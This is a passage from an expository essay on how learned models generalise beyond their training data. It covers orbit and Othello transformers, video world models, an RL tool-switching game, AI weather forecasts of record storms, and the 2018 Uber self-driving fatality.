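The shortest routes in the training data average about 40 directions, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn affects at most about one route in three. Roughly that share failed, which means the first network seldom recovered from even a single detour. Its training data contained only shortest routes, and so no examples of finding the way back from a wrong turn. Random walks contain many such examples, and the network trained on them still completed 51 per cent of routes at the highest detour rate when the researchers forced the turn it had rated least likely.

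The variety of the training data is the natural explanation, although the experiment doesn't isolate it. The random-walk network also trained on more routes: 91 million, compared with 31 million for the near-shortest network and 2.9 million for the shortest-route network. It was much larger than the shortest-route network, but the same size as the near-shortest one, which failed almost immediately.

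Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, showed the same pattern. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on synthetic games played almost perfectly. The test of legal moves had rated the two about equally. (Attackers have found gaps in Go programs by steering them into unusual positions.)

These metrics are imperfect guides to harm, since the random-walk network failed the compression test for half of the states and still handled detours well. The metrics also don't measure confidence. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each move in it a probability above 1 per cent, so a network that gives an illegal move 2 per cent fails in the same way as one that gives it 98 per cent.

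### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predict their positions very well. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force, $F=Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies when an orbit is no longer an ellipse, such as when another large body disturbs a planet. A model that used only the ellipses would be right about the position of nearly every planet on nearly every day.

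In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. For new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further on a small dataset) to output the gravitational force on a planet. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

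To see what law such predictions followed, they fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. When a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions instead, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

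Vafa and colleagues show that the network's forces were far from Newton's, but their evidence is too weak to establish their further conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, and searching for a formula to fit numbers that follow no simple formula can easily return a different one each time.

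A small planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the network cannot infer that mass from the trajectory, even though the force depends on it. The task might therefore seem unfair, but the fine-tuning data included two force values from every test system, and after that only the distance still varied. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is still wrong.

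Three general-purpose models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a small test. Each received the full trajectory of a planet and ten force values, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor. Because the test used only five solar systems and didn't label the forces, it is weak evidence about what such models can do when they know that a question is about gravity.

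The force test is a special case of what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a network on many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the true state of the world, and test how it generalises from each dataset to new inputs. If the network organises its inputs by that state, it should give similar outputs for two histories that lead to the same state, and often different outputs for two that lead to different states.

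On Othello, the results suggest that the networks had learned enough about the board to find the legal moves, but not the whole board. A transformer whose top move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time scored 0.63 out of 1 at telling apart boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves. Another network, fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. A transformer receives the whole history at every turn, so it can work out afresh what the next move requires without computing the rest of the board. The omission matters only when someone uses the network for a task that needs that information.

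### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to three choices in the network's design. The first was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own randomly chosen code, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Training on 20 billion tokens, the units of its input, only partly fixed this. A linear probe could recover a bin's position from its learned code with an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. These errors matter because the force depends on distance, which can't be calculated accurately from inaccurate positions.

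Using plain numbers instead of bins removes that problem but lets small errors build up, because the network predicts each position from its own earlier predictions. In the predicted orbits, planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. Its predictions were then more accurate than those of the best networks with bins.

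It still did not learn Newton's law. When the network could look back over 100 positions, probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. So Liu and colleagues cut the history to two positions. Newton's law needs no more, because over a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\vec a(\vec r_t)$$

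The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and $\vec a$ is the acceleration due to the sun. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse by geometry alone. With this short history, the $R^2$ rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

The network with the long history predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve through many points averages out the noise. An engineer who chose between the two networks by prediction error would discard the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would hold up better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

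Their world was also simpler than the earlier one, because the sun's pull was the same in every orbit. In Vafa and colleagues' world, the sun's mass varied from 0.5 to 5 times that of ours. Two positions aren't enough to work out that mass, so the same remedy would not work there unchanged. Also, a probe shows only that the network contains information about the force, not that its predictions depend on that information.

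### Do video models copy the nearest case?

Video generators are candidates for general world models because predicting the next frames of a scene seems to require some physics. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained such models on simulated videos of plain shapes that move and collide under classical mechanics. The models did well in situations like those in training but failed outside them, and making the models larger was not enough to fix this.

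Kang and colleagues found that in unfamiliar situations, the models imitated the closest training example. Closeness depended most on colour, then on size, velocity and shape. So a ball of a familiar colour at an unfamiliar speed may move like the training object of that colour, even though its motion should depend heavily on its velocity and not at all on its colour.

It is hard to check whether released video generators do the same. *PhysWeep* (2026) tried, but few of the generated clips were usable. In one test, only one of 110 attempts to make the generator LTX-Video show a pendulum outside the usual range produced a clip that passed the quality checks.

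*The Flip Test* (2026) evaluates 11 video models, including recent ones from Google and Nvidia, on pairs of starting frames that must lead to opposite outcomes. Only two models beat chance, and none did on simulated scenes. A model can score below chance because it fails every pair for which it predicts the same outcome twice. Larger models, newer versions and training specialised for robotics helped little.

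*Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse when a scene involved several physical laws in succession, each starting from the result of the one before, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws.

However, training can pick up an effect that hardly matters to the average error. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) adapted six video models to show a suspended object during an earthquake. The models were trained only to produce accurate video, with no term for physics, yet they learned a nonlinear law of the object's swing. The nonlinear terms make up just 0.74 per cent of the squared displacement in the training data. But a small effect that is always present is easier to learn than a large one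 that appears once in 1,000 videos. The models also failed to make the object swing when given only a single starting frame.

In *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence*, Xiao, Bao and colleagues (2026) study rare rules directly. Two objects collide in their artificial scenes, and the rule varies in how bouncy the objects are, how heavy one is relative to the other, or both. These properties have no effect until the objects touch. A model receives a demonstration video with a collision, then half a second of a new scene under the same rule, before any collision, and must predict the next five seconds. The researchers compute the new scene's future under both the demonstrated rule and a rule that was common in training, which lets them distinguish a preference for the common rule from ordinary inaccuracy. They also vary the frequency of the common rule, up to 16 times that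 of the rare one, while keeping the expected number of rare training examples fixed.

The design is better than the evidence obtained with it so far. The claim that models prefer the common rule is based mainly on a comparison of plotted trajectories, in which the predictions of one existing method, MaNGO, followed the common rule after the collision. This comparison can't show how often that happens.

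Xiao and colleagues also propose a method of their own, which compares the demonstration with rules from training and picks the rule $e$ with the lowest value of

$$E_e-\tau\ln n_e$$

where $E_e$ measures how badly the rule explains the demonstration, $n_e$ is how often it occurred in training, and $\tau$ is a setting. If one rule was 16 times as common as another, the rarer one must explain the demonstration better by $2.8\,\tau$. At $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian prior, which is right if new scenes contain the rules in the same proportions as the training data. A lower $\tau$ makes it easier to recognise a rare rule, at the price of more mistakes on common ones when the demonstration says little. In two-dimensional scenes, the method's average error in position was about half that of MaNGO, the best of the existing methods there. This average doesn't show how much of the gain came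 from rare rules.

### When the key stops working

In the collision scenes, a demonstration reveals the rule. An agent doing a task usually has to infer from its own failures that the normal rule no longer applies, and each failure may just be bad luck. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a game in which they could calculate exactly how much an agent should doubt the normal rule.

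The agent has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, and has two tools, a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80 per cent of the time and the hammer never does. But 5 per cent of the chests have changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure looks the same. After $k$ failures of the key, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the chest has changed as

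$$\pi(k)=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.2^{k}}$$

The probability $\pi$ that the key cannot work is 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. If only one attempt remains, the key succeeds with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$, so the agent should switch to the hammer once $\pi$ exceeds 44 per cent, which happens after the second failure.

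The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games produced by a scripted player, which switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$ after $k$ failures. The models learned these probabilities almost exactly, giving the hammer a probability of 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two. Changed chests were uncommon, but the games included hundreds of thousands of examples. With enough examples, a network can learn both a rule and the right amount of doubt about its exceptions.

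The model was next trained with reinforcement learning, in which it plays for itself and its successful actions become more likely. The only reward was for getting past the obstacle in time. Training lowered the hammer's probability from 22 to 10 per cent after one failure, when switching is premature, and raised it from 56 to 77 per cent after two, even though most successful games use the key. Across the conditions tested, training closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible policy.

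However, the model's probabilities no longer matched the true odds. After two failures there is still a 43 per cent chance that the chest is normal, but a perfectly trained agent would choose the hammer every time. Its choices would be better, but they would show no sign of doubt.

### Rare corrections that training never finds

The researchers then made the correct switch rarer in the original training games by replacing most of the scripted player's games with games by a stubborn player. This player kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to matter. When the switch appeared in one of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs learned to make it. When it appeared in one of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and those runs reduced the hammer's already low probability by between a quarter and a half. Since only the players differed,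 and not the chests, the rarity of the switch must have caused the failure.

This happens because the training algorithm, GRPO, works by comparing attempts at the same problem. The model makes a group of attempts, and GRPO makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every attempt ends in the same disaster, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Raising the penalty from 1 to 5,000 would not help, because every reward would still equal the group's average.

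So a group can teach the model to use the hammer only if at least one attempt switches in time and wins. The expected number of such successful groups in a run is

$$D=\sum_i r\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that a single attempt at problem $i$ switches in time and wins, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group and $r$ is the number of times each problem appears. The researchers can calculate $D$ from the original model before the training starts. From 400 runs, they estimated the probability that a run learns to switch as

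$$1-\exp\left[-\exp(-5.75+3.47\log_{10}D)\right]$$

which is about 10 per cent for 10 successful groups, 50 per cent for 35 and 90 per cent for 80.

This count explains why large groups did worse on the same budget of 102,400 attempts. Suppose that one attempt in 100 at a changed chest switches in time and wins. Groups of four give 25,600 groups, of which 1,280 concern changed chests, and about 50 of these contain a winner. Groups of 256 give 400 groups, of which 20 concern changed chests, and about 18 of these contain a winner. Many of the large groups contain more than one winner, but a second winner in the same group adds little. The formula gives a 69 per cent chance of success with the small groups and 23 per cent with the large ones. In the experiment with the most frequent switch, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of four and one of ten with groups of 256.

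The formula also predicted that the 90 failures resulted from too few attempts. With the switch in one of 232 decisions, the researchers gave ten runs four times as many attempts and another ten runs eight times as many. Fifteen of the 20 learned to switch, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted. If the switch were ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the original number of attempts to have a 50% chance of learning it.

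Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, in groups of 256, also raised the success rate from one in ten runs to ten in ten. Splitting a fixed budget into eight fresh starts lowered the rate from nine in ten to three in ten, because each restart discarded the progress so far.

The game had nine test rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine obstacles, and 138 for none. Because most runs fell at one of these extremes, a single success or failure near the threshold is a poor guide to the next run. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, so it had evidently learned something general about what to do when the usual tool fails.

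Each win in this game counts the same and few chests are changed, so an agent that never switches loses little on average. The experiment isolates one way an agent can fail to learn a correction it rarely needs, but it does not include the large losses that would make this failure serious.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated their tests with twelve variations of the training setup, including model sizes from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. The number of successful groups remained the best predictor in all of them. The number required was not always 35, and was two to three times as high at lower learning rates. Their combined formula also failed to predict the results for model sizes left out when fitting it, so it cannot be used to estimate the figure for a model thousands of times larger.

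The researchers ran a preliminary test on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters and ordinary pretraining. After one failure, its final version switched tools 95 per cent of the time where the usual pairing was weak, and 74 per cent where it was strong. So the strength of the model's earlier learning affected how it responded to failure. But it won only 60 per cent of normal games, mostly because it replied with actions the game did not accept, and the researchers could not run reinforcement learning on it.

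## Weather models tested on storms unlike their training data

Weather forecasting provides a similar test for much larger models. Instruments record what each storm did, so researchers can check forecasts of even the rarest events. Learned models now do very well on average. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report that GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, beat a leading physics-based model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. But forecasts are usually most valuable on the few days when the weather is extreme.

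A physics-based model calculates the motion of the air from equations, with approximations for processes too small for its grid. A learned model is a neural network $N_\theta$ that turns the present state of the global atmosphere, $x(t)$, into the state some hours later:

$$x(t+\Delta t)=N_\theta\bigl(x(t)\bigr)$$

For longer forecasts, the network uses its own output as the next input. Most of these networks train on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF also runs the physics-based models in most of the comparisons below.

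These networks choose no actions, and their forecasts don't change the weather, so there is no planner searching for favourable errors. People do act on the forecasts, though. If protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, it pays on average when the probability of the event exceeds $C/L$. A city that can spend 1 million to prevent a loss of 100 million should therefore act on any probability above 1 per cent. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison that used this rule to value forecasts from ECMWF's physical model and its learned model, AIFS. The physical model detected more of the extremes, which made it more valuable where protection was cheap relative to the loss. AIFS raised fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection was expensive.

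### Training without strong hurricanes

When a model fails on an extreme storm, it is usually hard to tell whether it failed because its training data lacked similar storms. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this by removing such storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned weather model that took relatively little compute to retrain. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

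Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues deleted from the training data every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and almost all storms of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another on data with a random quarter deleted but every strong storm kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights.

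The test consisted of 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h within 24 hours. The researchers ran the five networks of each version from 51 slightly different starting states, for 255 forecasts per version. In nearly all the forecasts by the two versions trained with strong storms, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast made without strong storms in the training data, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, and the model would have given "no signal that its forecast is inaccurate", as Sun and colleagues put it.

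The other storms gave similar results. When the researchers started the forecasts after a storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, the restricted model predicted that it would weaken back towards the range of the training data. Yet this model did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strongest ones. A cyclone's path depends mostly on winds over a large area, and these winds are not rare. The usual tests would therefore have given no reason to distrust the model.

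The restricted training data included pressures below 988 hPa in storms outside the tropics. These examples did not help, probably because those storms work differently from tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released when water condenses, and their winds strengthen markedly as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts, and their wind and pressure are much less closely related.

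Training on strong storms from one ocean helped the model predict them in another. Sun and colleagues trained one version without strong storms from the western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. Each predicted that storms would intensify in the basin whose strong storms had been left out, often to well below 970 hPa. The first version matched, on three of 13 western Pacific storms, the model trained on all the data. It did worse on the rest, perhaps because the western Pacific had supplied about half of all the strong storms.

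One might blame the failure on a lack of physics. A cyclone's winds approximately satisfy

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

where $V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ the distance from it, $Z$ the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a term for the earth's rotation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the training data included strong storms. The unrestricted model still forecast the storms' strength fairly well, much as the transformer trained on orbits predicted planets without Newton's law. So building the balance into the network might not improve its forecasts of unprecedented storms.

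This is strong evidence about cause, but it covers only one model and an extreme case. The strongest storms in the restricted training data were about Category 2, and the model was then tested on Category 5 storms. Models in use train on storms of every category, so the experiment is like testing them on a future cyclone far stronger than any on record.

### Unprecedented rain in Dubai

Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about as much as it usually gets in a year and a half, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). The flooding caused an estimated $3 billion in insured losses. In the ERA5 reanalysis, a 100 by 100 km area around the city averaged 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data of the AI weather models GraphCast and AIFS was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation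 versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that both models still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

A model could forecast the Dubai storm correctly in two ways. It could extrapolate from weaker storms near Dubai, or it could apply what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the paper calls translocation.

The training data contained many storms of the same type, with at least as much rain, elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north. The wettest produced 126 mm in 12 hours. Even around Dubai, the wind and the humidity each had precedents in the data, but their combination, which carried an unusual amount of moisture northwards, did not. The researchers also measured how small changes in the input at each place on earth affected the forecast of rain in Dubai. GraphCast's forecast depended slightly on conditions across almost the entire globe,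 and AIFS's on conditions across a wide band of latitudes.

The researchers acknowledge that a network can draw on information from distant places without having learned from distant storms. They also fine-tuned a model on altered training data, and they think the combined results suggest translocation. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms elsewhere would be the decisive test, but it was too expensive. Translocation is the likelier explanation because the experiment on ocean basins supports it, but it has not been proven for Dubai.

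GraphCast did much worse on the heaviest rain. Sun and colleagues tested it on the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included heavier rain than these storms brought. So a model can underestimate an extreme even when it doesn't have to extrapolate beyond its training data.

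Part of the reason is how such models are trained. Suppose 60 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal probability, and none on the other. A forecast of 60 mm for one town and none for the other has a squared error of 0 if right and $60^2+60^2=7{,}200$ if wrong, or 3,600 on average. A forecast of 30 mm for each town always has a squared error of $30^2+30^2=1{,}800$. Training that minimises squared error therefore favours the second forecast, although neither town will get 30 mm.

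A storm's location is harder to predict further ahead, so this smoothing increases with lead time. FuXi, a learned model with particularly strong smoothing, forecast a peak of about 25 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. Both forecasts were for the same unprecedented storm, so its rarity can't explain the difference.

Such a forecast may be a reasonable average that a user mistakes for a prediction of the peak, so a low peak doesn't mean that the model has learned a false limit on how hard it can rain. The hurricane experiment avoids this ambiguity because the versions differed only in their training data.

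### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, is the broadest test of models on unprecedented weather. Messori and colleagues describe it in detail. Zhang's team looked for temperatures and wind speeds in 2018 and 2020 that broke the training-period record at the same location. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. They compared ECMWF's physical model with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for operational use.

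The learned models mostly did better over all days, but the physical model did better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Zhang says in heise online's *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models* that the more a record exceeded earlier extremes, the more the models underestimated it. In AlphaGalileo's press release *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, he compares this to an "implicit ceiling" at values already observed.

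Messori and colleagues warn that scoring a model only on days that turned out to be extreme can be misleading, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. For example, a model that always forecasts temperatures 5 degrees too high would score well on record hot days. The finding that learned models predict too few records is less vulnerable to this problem, because a model that exaggerated extremes would predict too many.

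Smoothing is a more serious rival explanation, because it also reduces the number and size of predicted records. But it should matter little in short forecasts, and the physical model did better there too. Another team found that the physical model had smaller short-range errors than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, but not in ordinary summers. Poor extrapolation is therefore probably part of the explanation. There were far fewer separate events than broken records, because one heatwave can break records at thousands of neighbouring points.

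These results seem to conflict with the success in Dubai, where two models forecast much more rain than the local record. The ceiling evidently doesn't apply to each place separately. But Zhang's records were local too, and some must have had precedents elsewhere. Those precedents probably didn't help more partly because a precedent from another place is useful only if it involved the same kind of weather. A desert that regularly reaches 45 degrees may not provide a useful precedent for a heatwave in a cool, wet region.

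Relying on familiar patterns can also help learned models predict record-breaking weather. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the western plains of the United States and lowered the temperature by more than 34 degrees in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's arrival better than physical models, which moved it too slowly, but the learned models failed to predict its extreme sharpness. The researchers who studied the front speculate that the learned models had given it a typical speed, which happened to be right.

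### Typhoons that change direction

Storms can also take unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physical model on 104 cyclones in the north-west Pacific. Both models started from the same real-time data.

| Path | Storms | Largest mean error, Pangu-Weather | Largest mean error, physical model | Pangu-Weather's average error compared with the physical model's |
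|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 245 km | 277 km | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 400 km | 354 km | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 241 km | 403 km | 32.9% smaller |

The results for sudden turns fit the idea that learned models fail on rare patterns, but Pangu-Weather had its largest advantage on loops, which were even rarer. Each group had so few storms that a handful of cases could have produced either result.

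The paper's explanation is also hard to follow. It involves a large area of high pressure over the western Pacific that steers typhoons. In the paper's data, Pangu-Weather tended to do better than the physical model when this high was weak. But the paper then argues that learned models do worse when the high is weak, because a typhoon's path then depends more on its inner structure. The study is therefore a useful warning about one type of path, but weak evidence about the cause.

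### Newer models on 178 cyclones

Most of these tests used models that produce a single forecast. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026) tested three of these newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, against ECMWF's physical ensemble. They ran or collected about 50 forecasts per model for each of 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength.

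The learned models predicted where the storms would go better than the physical ensemble did. For storms in 2025, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability density than the physical ensemble did in about 90 per cent of cases. Its average log score was better by 0.93 nats, which corresponds to a density about 2.5 times as high. GenCast had a smaller advantage for storms from 2021 to 2023, with a density about 1.2 times as high as the physical ensemble's. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both forecast wind and pressure better than the physical ensemble, and by a wider margin around cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This suggests that learned models do well outside ordinary weather too.

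However, FGN and GenCast still tended to underestimate peak winds in short and medium-length forecasts, while the physical ensemble's average error stayed below 10 per cent. The study's results therefore match the earlier ones on intensity and largely match them on paths, which even the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms had predicted well. Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting a forecast with the right path but the wrong strength as a success in one study and a failure in another.

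The storms also differed in how far outside the training data they were. Hurricanes are rare, but 40 years of data include many. Chalumeau and colleagues did not select record-breaking storms or remove similar ones from training, so their results don't show that the new models can extrapolate. They also didn't report separate results for storms that turned suddenly.

It is less clear how much the newer designs themselves have changed the results. They smooth their forecasts less, which should help with extremes. But Messori and colleagues note that almost all tests on record-breaking weather used models that produce a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, and that few independent researchers have tested the newer ones. Even the advantage in predicting storm paths depends on the comparison. In an earlier benchmark, TCBench, an American physical ensemble beat the learned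 ensembles tested, though with different models, storms and scores.

The weak winds may also come from the training data, because ERA5 itself underestimates peak winds in cyclones. FGN and GenCast had further training on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds, but the storms they predicted remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 was the cause. If it was, the models had learned accurately from inaccurate data, and more storms from the same source would not correct them. (Another possible source of training data is artificial storms, such as the one that Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made by altering Hurricane Fiona in a weather-prediction model.)

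FGN and GenCast had still largely learned that storms with lower pressure have stronger winds, even though their storms were too weak. The rank correlation between lowest pressure and highest wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational data.

Forecasters can combine the strengths of learned and physical models. Messori and colleagues describe systems in which a learned model predicts the large-scale weather and a physical model calculates the local detail. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, one such system gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a physical model also supplied the large-scale weather.

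### Did the models become less certain when they were wrong?

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast with no estimate of uncertainty, so their output could not show that record-breaking weather was harder to predict than an ordinary day. One can create an ensemble from such a model by varying its starting state or its random starting weights, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet. But all 255 forecasts for Hurricane Lee from the version trained without strong storms had the same error. The five networks that produced them were trained independently but on the same incomplete data, so their agreement was not evidence that the forecasts were right.

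The newer models do estimate their uncertainty, and Chalumeau and colleagues checked these estimates by comparing the observed wind at each point with the ensemble. With 49 forecasts, the observed value can fall into 50 positions, from below all of them to above all of them. If the ensemble is calibrated, each position is equally likely, so the observation should fall in the lowest or highest position, outside the ensemble's range, 4 per cent of the time. For FGN and GenCast, it was outside too often for the highest wind at each point during a storm and in forecasts of medium length, so these models were overconfident. It was more often above the range than below it, so they also tended to predict winds that were too weak. The physical ensemble's range was generally too wide.

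These are averages over many storms, so they don't show whether an ensemble widened for the storms its model got most wrong, and none of these studies reports that it did. An ensemble could have widened for those storms and still been too narrow.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found a related fault in the usual learned models, where tiny disturbances grow much more slowly than in the real atmosphere or in physical models. There, even a tiny disturbance grows very quickly because errors in small, fast motions spread to larger ones, which is known as the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the slower growth in learned models to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions.

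They tested the explanation on four published versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps from 24 hours down to one hour. The one-hour version was trained on data with more of the fast motions, and tiny disturbances grew in it almost as quickly as in a physical model. But its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. In a simplified artificial atmosphere, networks trained on all the motions also reproduced the rapid growth, but their forecast errors were about seven times as large as those of networks trained only on slow, large-scale motions.

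So the omission that makes these models accurate can also make them underestimate how fast small errors grow. But it is probably not the main reason the cyclone ensembles were too narrow, because learned and physical ensembles spread at similar rates when the disturbances are larger and closer in size to real measurement errors.

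## Accidents and losses in systems already in use

Investigators can't rerun a road accident with one condition changed, as researchers could when they retrained a weather model without hurricanes. They have one event to work from, and the company that built the machine usually supplies the logs. But their reports concern real machines and real losses, which the experiments lacked. The useful questions in each case are what assumption was built into the system, how often it was true, what happened when it wasn't, and whether the system indicated any uncertainty.

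### The pedestrian with the bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

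| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
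| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Uber's software based its predictions on these labels. It generally expected a vehicle in a lane to travel along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly discarded the evidence that the woman was walking across the road.

The NTSB concluded that the design of Uber's system did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, which slightly overstates the flaw. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their speed that they would cross. To do so, it had to have labelled them as pedestrians without interruption, and it never labelled this woman as a pedestrian.

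A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would have left the car just enough room to stop. The car was still about 48 metres away. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², reaching that rate in about 1.4 seconds, so it could stop the car within about 42 metres. But it detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid a collision by braking within its limits. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such emergencies because the company worried about false alarms, and the operator got no warning during that second. The alarm then sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown, but the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

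Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the previous eighteen months, the whole fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode. Another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of them, and none involved an Uber hitting a pedestrian. Judging the assumption about where people cross requires knowing how many people the cars had met crossing away from a crosswalk. A count of trips doesn't provide that number, though the fleet's record would have made the assumption look safe.

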